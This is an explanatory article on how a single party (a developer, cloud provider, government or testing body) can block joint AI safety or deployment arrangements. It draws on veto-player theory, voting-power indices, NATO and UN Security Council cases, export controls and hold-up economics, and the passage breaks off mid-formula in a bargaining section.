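# How One Party Can Block a Joint AI Safety or Deployment Agreement by Refusing Access or Permission

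## What it means for one party to block a joint arrangement

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for all customers.

In a joint arrangement on AI safety or deployment, several organisations agree to test, release, share or restrict AI models together. Most concern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. These arrangements tend to depend on things that a single participant controls: the compute (chips and data-centre capacity) that runs a model, the model itself, or the legal permission to release it. A participant that can stop the whole arrangement by withholding its part has a veto, even if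 no document uses the word.

The general term for such a participant is a veto player. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He was comparing parliaments and presidencies, and argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The definition also fits companies and testing bodies fairly well, because it depends only on whether an actor's agreement is necessary.

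### Voting, access and permission

A voting veto is a right under an agreement's rules to stop a decision by voting against it or withholding a signature. An access veto is the power to stop an arrangement by withholding something it needs, such as a base, a data centre or a model. A permission veto is a legal or contractual power to refuse consent to an act, such as releasing a model or using it for a given purpose.

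A party can hold any one of these without the other two. A small state in an alliance that decides by unanimity has a voting veto even if it contributes no troops or territory. A cloud company with no seat in the talks between developers and governments may still be able to stop a model from running on its machines. In June 2026 the US government needed neither a vote nor control of Anthropic's servers, because it had an export control, a law that requires government permission to transfer goods, technology or access to foreigners.

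An arrangement can also be subject to both an access veto and a permission veto. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, point out that Europe gets its best cyber capability from a private firm, which needs a licence that a foreign state can cancel at any time. A European agency in that position needs both the firm and the state to keep agreeing, because either can block its access.

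The kind of veto matters most to parties trying to get round it. If the veto is a voting veto, they can change the voting rule or act outside the agreement. If it is an access veto, they need another supplier. Switching suppliers is little help against a permission veto if the same law binds the new supplier too. The parties then need a licence, a court ruling, a change in the law or a supplier in a different jurisdiction.

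### When control amounts to a veto

A party can veto a joint arrangement if it controls something the arrangement needs, no substitute is available in time, and it is free to refuse. Many organisations control something that an AI project uses, but most could not stop the project because they don't meet all three conditions.

These tests adapt resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's 1978 account of power between organisations. According to Jaquette's summary in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, one organisation's dependence on another grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it and the lack of alternatives. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) reviewed how management scholars had used the theory and found that the vast majority of citations were ceremonial, but that studies of mergers,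 alliances and company boards had largely supported the hypotheses drawn from it. Pfeffer and Salancik treated dependence as a matter of degree, and a veto is the extreme case.

Whether an input is needed has little to do with its cost or volume. Chip production can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Losing one input can halt output far downstream even when every other component is available. The supplier of a cheap chemical may therefore pass this test when the supplier of an expensive building does not.

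Market concentration is a first indication of whether substitutes exist. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and that Taiwan has 92 per cent of leading-edge logic fabrication. It puts the combined market share of the top three cloud companies at 63 per cent. Going by these figures, a customer could, at least in principle, replace its cloud provider but mostly could not replace its chip supplier.

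Whether one party can block an arrangement can also depend on timing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Europe, Russia and China all funded satellite navigation systems because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis. Together, these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. They now weaken the American veto over navigation, but they couldn't have helped anyone who lost GPS before they were built.

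Some substitutes only partly replace what was refused. When British and American government testers ran the model Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network in July 2026, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone with enough compute can download and run it. A security team that had lost access to its American model could have switched to Kimi K3, though it would probably have found fewer flaws. Likewise, denying an attacker one model prevents little harm if the attacker can use another for the same purpose.

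The easiest test to overlook is whether a party is free to refuse. Jaquette gives the example of an electric company, which sells something every organisation needs but cannot simply decline to sell it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts two ways for governments to gain access to AI models. The European Union's AI Office has published statutory powers to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, so a developer under those rules cannot lawfully veto the inspection. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give early access to their most capable models voluntarily, so they formally keep a veto. RUSI doubts that this formal veto means much, since a company already in dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse.

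### Refusal, delay, conditions and withdrawal

Delay can block a joint arrangement as completely as refusal when the arrangement's value depends on acting early, as with a model meant to find software flaws before attackers do. Delay also leaves the other parties unsure whether they will get consent, while an outright refusal lets them start looking for an alternative.

Conditional consent means agreeing to an arrangement only on certain terms, and it is common when both sides want the arrangement to go ahead in some form. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That narrowed the release without forbidding it.

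Withdrawing consent after others have begun to rely on it causes damage that refusing at the start would have avoided. Anthropic had opened its programme for cyber defenders to European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ten days before the June order shut them out. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations stopped in the middle of tasks.

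A holdout is a party that delays or refuses consent, either because it has a real objection or because it wants better terms. The term is most common in land deals, where a developer needs every plot on a site and one owner will not sell. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, adopt an earlier distinction between honest holdouts, who ask no more than the plot is worth to them, and strategic holdouts, who ask for more because they can. The two are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and either can stop the project.

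In their own model, the last owner to sell gets the higher price. A buyer purchases plots one after another, every sale is final, and a single plot is worth less to the buyer than to its owner. Suppose there are two plots that their owners value at 30 each, and the buyer values the finished project at 100 and one plot alone at nothing. By the time the buyer reaches the second owner, the first plot is already paid for, so the two of them split the 70 by which the project's value exceeds the second owner's 30, and the price is 65. The buyer foresees this and pays the first owner only 32.5. If the project were worth 80, which is still more than the 60 at which the owners value their land, the buyer would expect a loss and buy neither plot.

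The problem in the model comes from the order of the deals and from commitments that the buyer cannot undo, even though nobody lies or miscalculates. It closely resembles hold-up, in which one side demands new terms after the other has made investments it cannot recover.

### The chain behind a frontier model

Chipmakers can withhold future deliveries. Their veto mainly affects the next model, because a developer that already has enough chips can keep running the current one. Cloud providers rent out the capacity to train and run models, so they can also withdraw it from a model already in use.

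The developer can withhold the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), access through its own service, or knowledge of how the safeguards work. Withholding access can also affect customers who buy the model through other firms. Anthropic, for example, had to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as on its own platform. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up most of this power because it cannot recall the copies.

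An evaluator, a government or independent body that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, can withhold its staff, its methods and its verdict. This blocks a release only if a law or a promise requires the release to wait for the verdict. The evaluator also needs the developer to give it access, so each has some leverage over the other.

Governments can withhold licences and approvals from anyone under their jurisdiction, which may include every other party in the chain. Users have the least power to block. One customer among millions stops nothing by leaving, but a power company can keep a model off its own network by refusing to run it there. Users can also object to terms. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 and acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers.

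One organisation can hold several links in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. Amazon also had several roles in the events of June 2026. It offered Anthropic's models on its cloud, its researchers wrote the report on a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the government's order, and it then joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for judging such weaknesses. A company with several roles can give consent in one and withhold it in another, which makes it hard for partners to tell where it stands.

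### Five parties and a joint test

Suppose two developers (A and B), a cloud provider (C), a government (G) and a testing body (T) agree to test the developers' new models jointly before release and then share them with selected defenders. The defenders are organisations that use the models to find and fix flaws in their own software. T runs the tests on C's machines. Some of the defenders are abroad, and G's export law covers them.

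| Party | What it controls | What its refusal could block |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Its own model and the details of its safeguards | Any test of A's model, and defenders' access to it |
| Developer B | Its own model and the details of its safeguards | The same for B's model, and any comparison of the two |
| Cloud provider C | The machines for the tests and for defenders' use | Testing and sharing, until A and B find other machines |
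| Government G | Export licences, and any power it has over release | Sharing with foreign defenders, and perhaps release itself |
| Testing body T | Testers, methods and the joint report | The report, and release too if release must wait for it |

If the agreement also requires all five parties to approve each new defender, every party gains a voting veto over the list. Requiring only four of the five to approve removes that veto but does not change the table. A could lose the vote on a defender and still refuse to give that defender its model.

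A party may agree to one part of the plan and refuse another. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments, outside evaluators and cyber defenders, and notes that developers have handled each group differently. A might grant access to T's testers but refuse it to the defenders. G might want early access for its own agencies but refuse the licences that foreign defenders need.

How readily a party refuses depends partly on its outside option, which is what it would have if no agreement were reached. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a woman selling her house who already has a fixed offer from another buyer. Accepting that offer would end the talks. He distinguishes this outside option from her inside option, which is what she has during the talks, in this case the use of the house. A has a decent outside option if the law lets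 it release its model after private tests. T's is poor, because without the agreement it may have no model to test. T can also refuse, but it would give up most of what it wanted from the agreement.

### Blocking a danger and blocking a safeguard

Whether the power to block is welcome depends on what it stops. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all care about the common good and can each launch an initiative alone. If each acts on personal judgement, the group launches more often than it should, because a single member who overrates the benefits can go ahead. This is a reason to give the other members a veto.

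Suppose five parties each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a safe plan for a dangerous one, independently of the others. If each has a veto, the chance that at least one blocks a safe plan is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If each is equally likely to mistake a dangerous plan for a safe one, and any of them can go ahead alone, a dangerous plan also has about a 41 per cent chance of going ahead. Giving all five a veto would reduce that chance to one in 100,000. Real parties read the same reports and share some interests, so their errors would overlap and the true figures would be less extreme.

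In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) call for a protected veto over the transfer of AI research to military use, with triggers fixed in advance, collective decisions and a right of appeal. They argue that ethics reviews without the power to refuse let everyone disclaim responsibility. The limits they put on the veto seem sensible, but their formal model does not show that it would work, because the model assumes 100 per cent enforcement wherever a binding veto exists.

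A party that is blocked may still accept that the other party should have the power to block it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process, but objected that the June order did not meet that standard. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's handling of the flaws in its model. A definition of a veto cannot settle their disagreement about whether there was a danger serious enough to justify the order.

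The effect of a veto also depends on what happens without an agreement, because that is the outcome the veto preserves. If A may release its model without a joint report, T's refusal to test removes a safeguard but doesn't stop the release. If A has to wait for the report, the same refusal keeps the model from both the public and the defenders.

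## Votes that require every member's consent

NATO and the World Trade Organization decide by unanimity, so any member can block a decision. How much this obstructs joint action depends on the members' preferences and on whether the others can act elsewhere when a vote fails.

### How extra veto players narrow the choices

In Tsebelis's theory, the status quo is the policy that stays in force unless the players agree to change it. Each veto player accepts only policies it prefers to the status quo, so a new policy can be adopted only if every veto player prefers it. Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the winset of the status quo.

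Suppose the five parties from the earlier example (developers A and B, cloud provider C, government G and testing body T) test each new model for four weeks and are considering a different period. Each has an ideal length and prefers whatever comes closer to it. T would like ten weeks, so it prefers anything between four and sixteen weeks to the current four. A would like six, so it prefers anything between four and eight. If only T and A have vetoes, they can agree on any period between four and eight weeks. If B, which would like five, also has a veto, the range narrows to between four and six. If C, which would like three, has one too, no change is possible, because C rejects every longer period and the others reject every shorter one.

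Giving G a veto makes no difference, because its ideal of eight weeks lies between those of A and T, so any change that suits both of them also suits G. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the other players "absorb" such a player. He gives the example of the French president, whose signature the government needs for its decrees. When President Mitterrand faced a hostile right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws instead. A president from the majority's own camp would have had no reason to use the same veto. Counting the signatures that an agreement requires can therefore overstate how hard it is to change, since ten like-minded testing bodies may be less of an obstacle than two hostile governments.

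The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If everyone except C has a veto, T could propose just under six weeks and the others would accept, while B would propose five. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) calls the player who makes such take-it-or-leave-it offers the agenda setter. The agenda setter's advantage shrinks as the range of acceptable changes narrows.

Tsebelis's main example of a group escaping unanimity is the European Union. An informal agreement, the Luxembourg compromise, had made unanimity the norm among its governments. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, and within five years the members had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new rule was not the only cause, since the governments that accepted it already wanted a single market.

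A veto leaves the parties with whatever happens without an agreement, and *Decision Making in Political Systems* points out that this default may be something harmful rather than the old policy. For example, a joint testing agreement might expire every year unless all five parties renew it. Any one party could then end the testing by vetoing renewal, whereas under a permanent agreement the same veto would let it stop the others from ending the testing.

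### The chance that everyone agrees

If each of the five parties independently consents to a plan with probability 0.9, all five consent with probability 0.59, which matches the earlier 41 per cent chance that at least one would block. With ten parties, the chance of agreement is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a 90 per cent chance of agreement, each party would have to consent with probability 0.98 if there were five parties, and 0.99 if there were ten.

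Independence is a strong assumption. If the parties always made the same decision, the chance that all consent would be 0.9 however many there were. Partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the plan has a flaw so obvious that everyone refuses, and that the parties otherwise decide independently. If each party still refuses 10 per cent of the time overall, the chance that all consent is about 0.72 for five parties and about 0.55 for ten.

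Correlation can also lower the chance of agreement, because rivals may refuse for opposite reasons, so that whatever satisfies one makes another refuse. If no two of the five parties ever refused the same plan, the chance of agreement would fall to 0.5. With ten such parties it would fall to zero, because one of them would always object. Adding members with similar concerns therefore reduces the chance of agreement by less than simple multiplication suggests, while adding a rival may reduce it by more.

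### Voting power in the Security Council

Political scientists also try to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member. The best-known measure is the Shapley-Shubik power index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. Imagine that the members join a coalition in support of a proposal one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to pass it. A member's index is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which that member is pivotal:

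index of member *i* = (orders in which *i* is pivotal) ÷ *n*!

Here *n* is the number of members and *n*! is the number of orders in which they can arrive.

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. A non-procedural resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's power as the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that member turns it from losing to winning. If abstentions by permanent members count as vetoes, an elected member does this only when it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the members who join earlier and 6! for those who join later, so the elected member's index is 84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or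 about 0.19 per cent. The ten elected members together have less than 2 per cent, and the permanent members share the rest equally, with about 19.6 per cent each. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives the same figures.

The ratio of about 100 to 1 depends heavily on the choice of index. In *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, Abe (2026) reports that it falls to about 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations of votes in which a member can change the result, and to 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan-Packel index, which includes only winning coalitions that need every one of their members. He notes that critics and supporters of a voting rule can each pick the index that suits them. One basis for choosing between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices is whether members vote independently. According to *Voting power in the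 Council of the European Union* (2023), the Banzhaf index gives the chance of casting the decisive vote when they do, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives it when their preferences tend to move together.

Neither index measures how often a group will reach a decision. In the five-party example, each party has a Shapley-Shubik index of 20 per cent whether all five must consent or three votes are enough. Abe makes the same point about his own measure of concentration, which gives a nine-member group the same score whether it needs nine votes or five.

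The usual calculation also ignores abstention. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but since 1946 the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Felsenthal and Machover (2014) calculate in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* that if every member must vote yes or no, only 848 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns (2.6 per cent) pass a resolution. Allowing permanent members to abstain raises the figure to 4 per cent and lowers the ratio of a permanent member's Banzhaf power to a non-permanent member's from 10:1 to roughly 2:1. These percentages treat every voting pattern as equally likely, so they don't indicate what share of real resolutions pass.

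Real members also have known allies and opponents. In *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*, O'Neill (1996) adjusted the index for likely alliances, using votes in the UN General Assembly after the Soviet Union broke up. On this measure, veto members in outlying positions, such as China, had especially high power, and states without vetoes had almost none. However, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it sat on the Council, which suggests that even a vote without a veto has some value.

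### When the most pessimistic member decides

The unilateralist's curse, described earlier, makes a group act too often when any member can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a "spoiler" version, in which any member can block an initiative that needs everyone. The two cases are mathematically the same with the sign reversed, so in the spoiler version the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate of the plan's value instead of the most optimistic.

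In the model, each member's estimate of a plan's value is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed random error. No member is selfish and each estimate is right on average, yet a group in which everyone has a veto still blocks too many good plans.

A careful member can correct for this without talking to the others. Its veto matters only when everyone else has consented, and their consent is evidence that the plan is better than the member thinks. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far members should adjust when the values of plans vary as widely as members' errors in estimating them. Applied to vetoes, their figures imply that each of two members should block only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations below zero. With four members, the threshold is one standard deviation below zero. They also recommend a majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate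 instead of the lowest.

This advice assumes that all members want the same thing and have equally good information. A testing body that has found a dangerous capability in a model should share the results if it can, but it should not give way merely because four parties who haven't seen them are happy to proceed. When members want different things, a veto may involve no mistake. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interests, though they think others may come from different judgements about the common good. The United States, for example, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason lies behind a veto, or whether a holdout is honest or strategic.

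### Why states still insist on unanimity

Many international organisations require unanimity despite these drawbacks. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, attribute this to the lack of an outside authority that can force a state to carry out a decision it voted against. In their model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part, and no member knows in advance which side of a future issue it will be on. With outside enforcement, they would almost always do best under some form of majority rule. Without it, an outvoted member complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it would gain by staying out.

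An example shows how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose a successful action is worth 1 to each of five members, but taking part imposes a burden of 0.5 on a supporter and 1.6 on an opponent. A supporter then gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.6. With three supporters and two opponents, the group still gains 0.3 in total, so a simple majority is the best rule on average. If each member is equally likely to support or oppose any action, majority rule is worth about 0.078 per member in each round, five times as much as unanimity.

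An outvoted member, however, can save 0.6 immediately by refusing to take part. Even if refusing ended all cooperation permanently, the member would comply only if it valued each round at about 88 per cent or more of the one before. Less patient members, or governments that expect to lose office soon, would refuse. Majority decisions would then fail, and unanimity would be the best rule the group could sustain, because it never requires members to act against their own interests. Requiring four votes out of five would not solve the problem, because the one outvoted member would still save 0.6 by refusing.

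In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences. Future cooperation is worth more to such a group, so an outvoted member has more to lose by defecting. They also predict that some organisations will keep unanimity for high-stakes issues and use majorities for technical ones. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

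Their explanation fits best when one defector can ruin the action for everybody, as a member of a customs union can by letting goods in at a lower tariff, and less well when the others can proceed without the objector. It also assumes that members start out alike, which is untrue of the Security Council. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics describes research on unequal members in which states whose cooperation is hardest to secure get a veto, those that might not comply get extra votes, and those that will comply anyway get no special treatment. On this view, the permanent members received vetoes because the organisation could neither coerce them nor do without them.

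A group can also soften a unanimity rule without outvoting anyone. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, researchers who study voting rules found strong support for unanimity with constructive abstention, which lets a member stand aside without blocking the rest. EU leaders improvised something similar on 14 December 2023. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, willingly left the room, which allowed the other 26 leaders to agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

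### The Security Council and Uniting for Peace

The best-known procedure for bypassing a veto originated in the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because Taiwan's government still held China's seat. The Council did not count the Soviet absence as a veto and called on UN members to help South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August and on 6 September vetoed an American draft resolution condemning North Korea's continued defiance.

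The United States and its allies then turned to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the resolution lets the Assembly take up the matter and recommend collective measures, which can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A majority of UN members or nine members of the Council (originally seven) can call an emergency session. The Council's vote to call one counts as procedural, so permanent members can't veto it.

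The procedure was used most successfully during the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, under a secret plan with Britain and France. The next day, Britain and France vetoed an American draft that called on Israel to withdraw. On 31 October the Council voted seven to two, over British and French objections, to call an emergency Assembly session. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire on 2 November and set up a peacekeeping force within days. Britain and France stopped fighting on the night of 6 November and had withdrawn their troops by late December. The Assembly's vote probably mattered less than the United States' refusal to support the pound during a run on the currency, because Britain could not afford to go on without that support.

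Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the procedure's limits without that kind of pressure. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that demanded its withdrawal. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by the same margin, and Russia's vote against did not block it. On 2 March the Assembly demanded a withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russia ignored the demand. The Assembly can recommend measures but can't impose binding sanctions or order anyone to use force. The procedure therefore allowed a vote on the demand, but Russia could still veto any attempt by the Council to enforce it.

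In April 2022 the Assembly also decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto can use the debate to explain its decision publicly, but it does not have to withdraw the veto.

Changing the Council's rule would be more direct. Gould and Rablen (2017) compared the voting reforms in 11 proposals and found that only one, requiring two negative votes from permanent members for a veto, would reliably make the Council both fairer and more efficient. One permanent member's pessimistic judgement could then no longer block a resolution. But the change would require amending the Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify an amendment, so any one of them could block it.

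### Finland and Sweden wait for NATO

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022. An applicant needs a unanimous invitation, and every existing member must then ratify its accession. NATO had 30 members at the time, so each application needed 30 ratifications, many of them by national parliaments. If each member had independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 30 would do so would have been about 55 per cent.

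Turkey blocked the opening of talks on the day Finland and Sweden applied. It accused both countries, and Sweden in particular, of sheltering members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has fought the Turkish state for decades. It wanted them to extradite suspects, end support for related Kurdish groups in Syria and lift restrictions on arms exports that they had imposed after a Turkish offensive there in 2019. On 28 June the three governments signed a memorandum in Madrid that gave Turkey much of what it wanted. Finland and Sweden promised to deal quickly with extradition requests and confirmed that they had no arms embargo against Turkey. The next day NATO invited them to join.

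The memorandum lifted only the first veto. By early October, all 30 members except Turkey and Hungary had ratified. Turkey said Sweden had not kept its promises, and relations worsened in January 2023 after a far-right politician burned a Quran outside the Turkish embassy in Stockholm. Hungary made fewer specific demands and complained mainly about Swedish criticism of its democracy.

Finland had hoped to join with Sweden, but in March 2023 Turkey agreed to treat the two applications separately. Hungary and Turkey ratified Finland's accession within days of each other, and Finland joined on 4 April. Sweden passed a tougher anti-terrorism law, and in July President Erdoğan agreed to send Sweden's accession to the Turkish parliament. He later also linked the vote to an American sale of F-16 fighter jets, and parliament did not approve the accession until January 2024. Hungary's parliament approved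 it on 26 February, three days after Sweden's prime minister visited Budapest and the two countries announced a deal for four Swedish fighters. Sweden joined on 7 March 2024, nearly 22 months after applying, compared with less than 11 months for Finland.

NATO had no procedure for admitting Finland or Sweden over a member's objection, so their supporters tried to make the wait less risky. Britain had exchanged security assurances with both countries a week before they applied, and from July 2022 their representatives could attend NATO meetings but not vote. The allies' collective defence guarantee still did not cover them until they joined. Splitting the applications helped Finland, because the objections to Sweden no longer held it back, but did little for Sweden, which had to negotiate alone.

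### Defence planning for Turkey, February 2003

In January 2003, the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, asked NATO to start planning how to defend Turkey if Iraq attacked it. The plans covered surveillance aircraft, Patriot air-defence missiles and units to deal with chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Belgium objected. They said they would defend Turkey if necessary, but that planning for war at that point would undercut the UN weapons inspectors and suggest that the alliance thought war was inevitable.

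On 6 February NATO's secretary general, George Robertson, tried a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. France and Belgium objected on 10 February, with Germany's support. Turkey responded the same day by invoking Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which entitles any member that feels threatened to consult its allies.

Robertson then moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, which had 18 members instead of 19 because France had not sat on it since leaving NATO's integrated military command in 1966. The committee also decided by consensus, so Germany and Belgium still had vetoes. They gave way on 16 February after a day of talks. The agreed statement said that the decision concerned only the defence of Turkey and did not prejudge later decisions by NATO or the Security Council. The committee authorised the deployments on 19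 February, and the first surveillance aircraft reached Turkey a week later.

Moving the decision to another committee removed France's veto, and the limited wording persuaded Germany and Belgium. It's hard to say whether either change would have been enough alone. Germany and Belgium may have found it easier to compromise once France was no longer taking part, but the change of committee could not have overcome a firm refusal from either. Turkey also lost about a month to the dispute. The delay did little harm, because the war did not begin until 20 March and Iraq never attacked Turkey. Turkey had itself refused on 1 March to let American ground troops cross its territory.

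The same route no longer exists. France rejoined the integrated command in 2009, and NATO dissolved the Defence Planning Committee the following year.

### Export controls with Russia inside the group

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its control lists cover some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Members change the lists by consensus, usually at a meeting each December. Russia has been a member since the group began in 1996, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling members.

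In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the members agreed to add controls on software for designing gate-all-around field-effect transistors, a new type that chipmakers use in their most advanced processors. After the invasion, many members were using export controls to deny Russia the technologies on the lists, but every addition to the lists still needed Russia's consent. The December meetings of 2022 and 2023 produced mostly minor changes, and Western officials have blamed Russia for blocking other proposals. Members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia stopped. Russia has made no public demand that the other members could meet in return for its consent.

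Like-minded members adopted the missing controls under their own laws instead of trying to change the rule. Spain did so in 2023, and France, Britain, Japan, Canada and others followed in 2024. Their lists covered much the same items, including quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own version, which included the technology for making gate-all-around transistors. It required licences for exports worldwide but exempted many shipments to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The exemption gave other governments a reason to match the American list without a joint vote. A year later the European Commission expanded the EU's common list to include items that the multilateral groups had failed to adopt.

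This was easier than getting round a veto in NATO because the arrangement's lists had never been binding. Each state had to put them into its own law, so Russia could block a common list but could not stop other states from adopting national controls. Without a common list for the new items, however, exporters now face national lists that differ in detail and timing. Wassenaar members outside the like-minded group have no shared commitment to control those items, so a buyer whom one country refuses may find a supplier in another.

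## What a party can demand for its consent

Turkey set terms for admitting Sweden to NATO, but Russia has publicly set none for agreeing to new Wassenaar controls. When a veto holder wants something, what it can get depends mostly on how well the other parties would do without its consent. Its bargaining position can become much stronger once they have spent money on the project.

### Hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. Once it is installed, the next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will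 still do better by accepting than by switching. If there were no other customer nearby, the owner could only move the press, which would earn $1,000 a day elsewhere after running costs. The publisher could then cut the payment to about $2,500.

A party can gain this leverage without having a monopoly at the start. The owner may have had dozens of publishers to choose from and became dependent on one only by installing the press. Similarly, a developer might choose freely among cloud providers when it plans a joint test, then become dependent on one after adapting its software and moving its data.

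The press owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper that cannot quickly find another press loses heavily if the owner stops printing, so a threat to remove the press is credible even if a court would eventually forbid it. Klein and colleagues point out that both sides can hide what they are doing behind excuses that are hard to disprove. The publisher can plead poor business, and the owner can invent breakdowns. A cloud provider could similarly claim a shortage of chips.

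Their main historical case is General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This exclusivity protected Fisher's investment in equipment specialised to General Motors' cars, but it also kept General Motors from turning to other suppliers. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than it charged other carmakers, and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply. General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. In 1926 General Motors, which already owned 60 per cent of Fisher, bought the rest. Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed that Fisher had exploited its customer, but the contract still indicates what each side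 feared.

No contract covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the owner of an asset keeps the "residual rights of control", meaning the right to decide every use of it that the contract has not given away. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and later wants a second printing, the printer who owns the press can refuse, and so can charge more for agreeing. A contract to run developer A's model on provider C's machines might not cover whether an outside body can test it there. C could then demand something in return for a permission that nobody had thought about when they signed.

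In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always strike a deal because they are fully informed and renegotiating costs them nothing. The damage comes earlier, when the managers invest. Each knows that the final split will depend partly on what would happen if talks failed, so each chooses investments partly to suit a breakdown that never occurs. Having one firm buy the other does not reliably solve this, because the manager who loses control may invest worse even if the one who gains it invests better.

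### How the parties divide the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should expect from a bargain if they are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that they leave no joint gain unused, that a symmetrical situation produce a symmetrical result, and that removing options they would not have chosen make no difference. The only outcome that meets these conditions, however each side's preferences are scaled, is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. If they can pay each other in money, both gain the same amount.

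The economist Eric Rasmusen's intuition for an equal split is that whoever has the bigger share would lose more if talks broke down, and so has less reason to be tough.

With money, the result for cloud provider C in the five-party example is:

C's share = *c* + (*V* − *c* − *d*) ÷ 2

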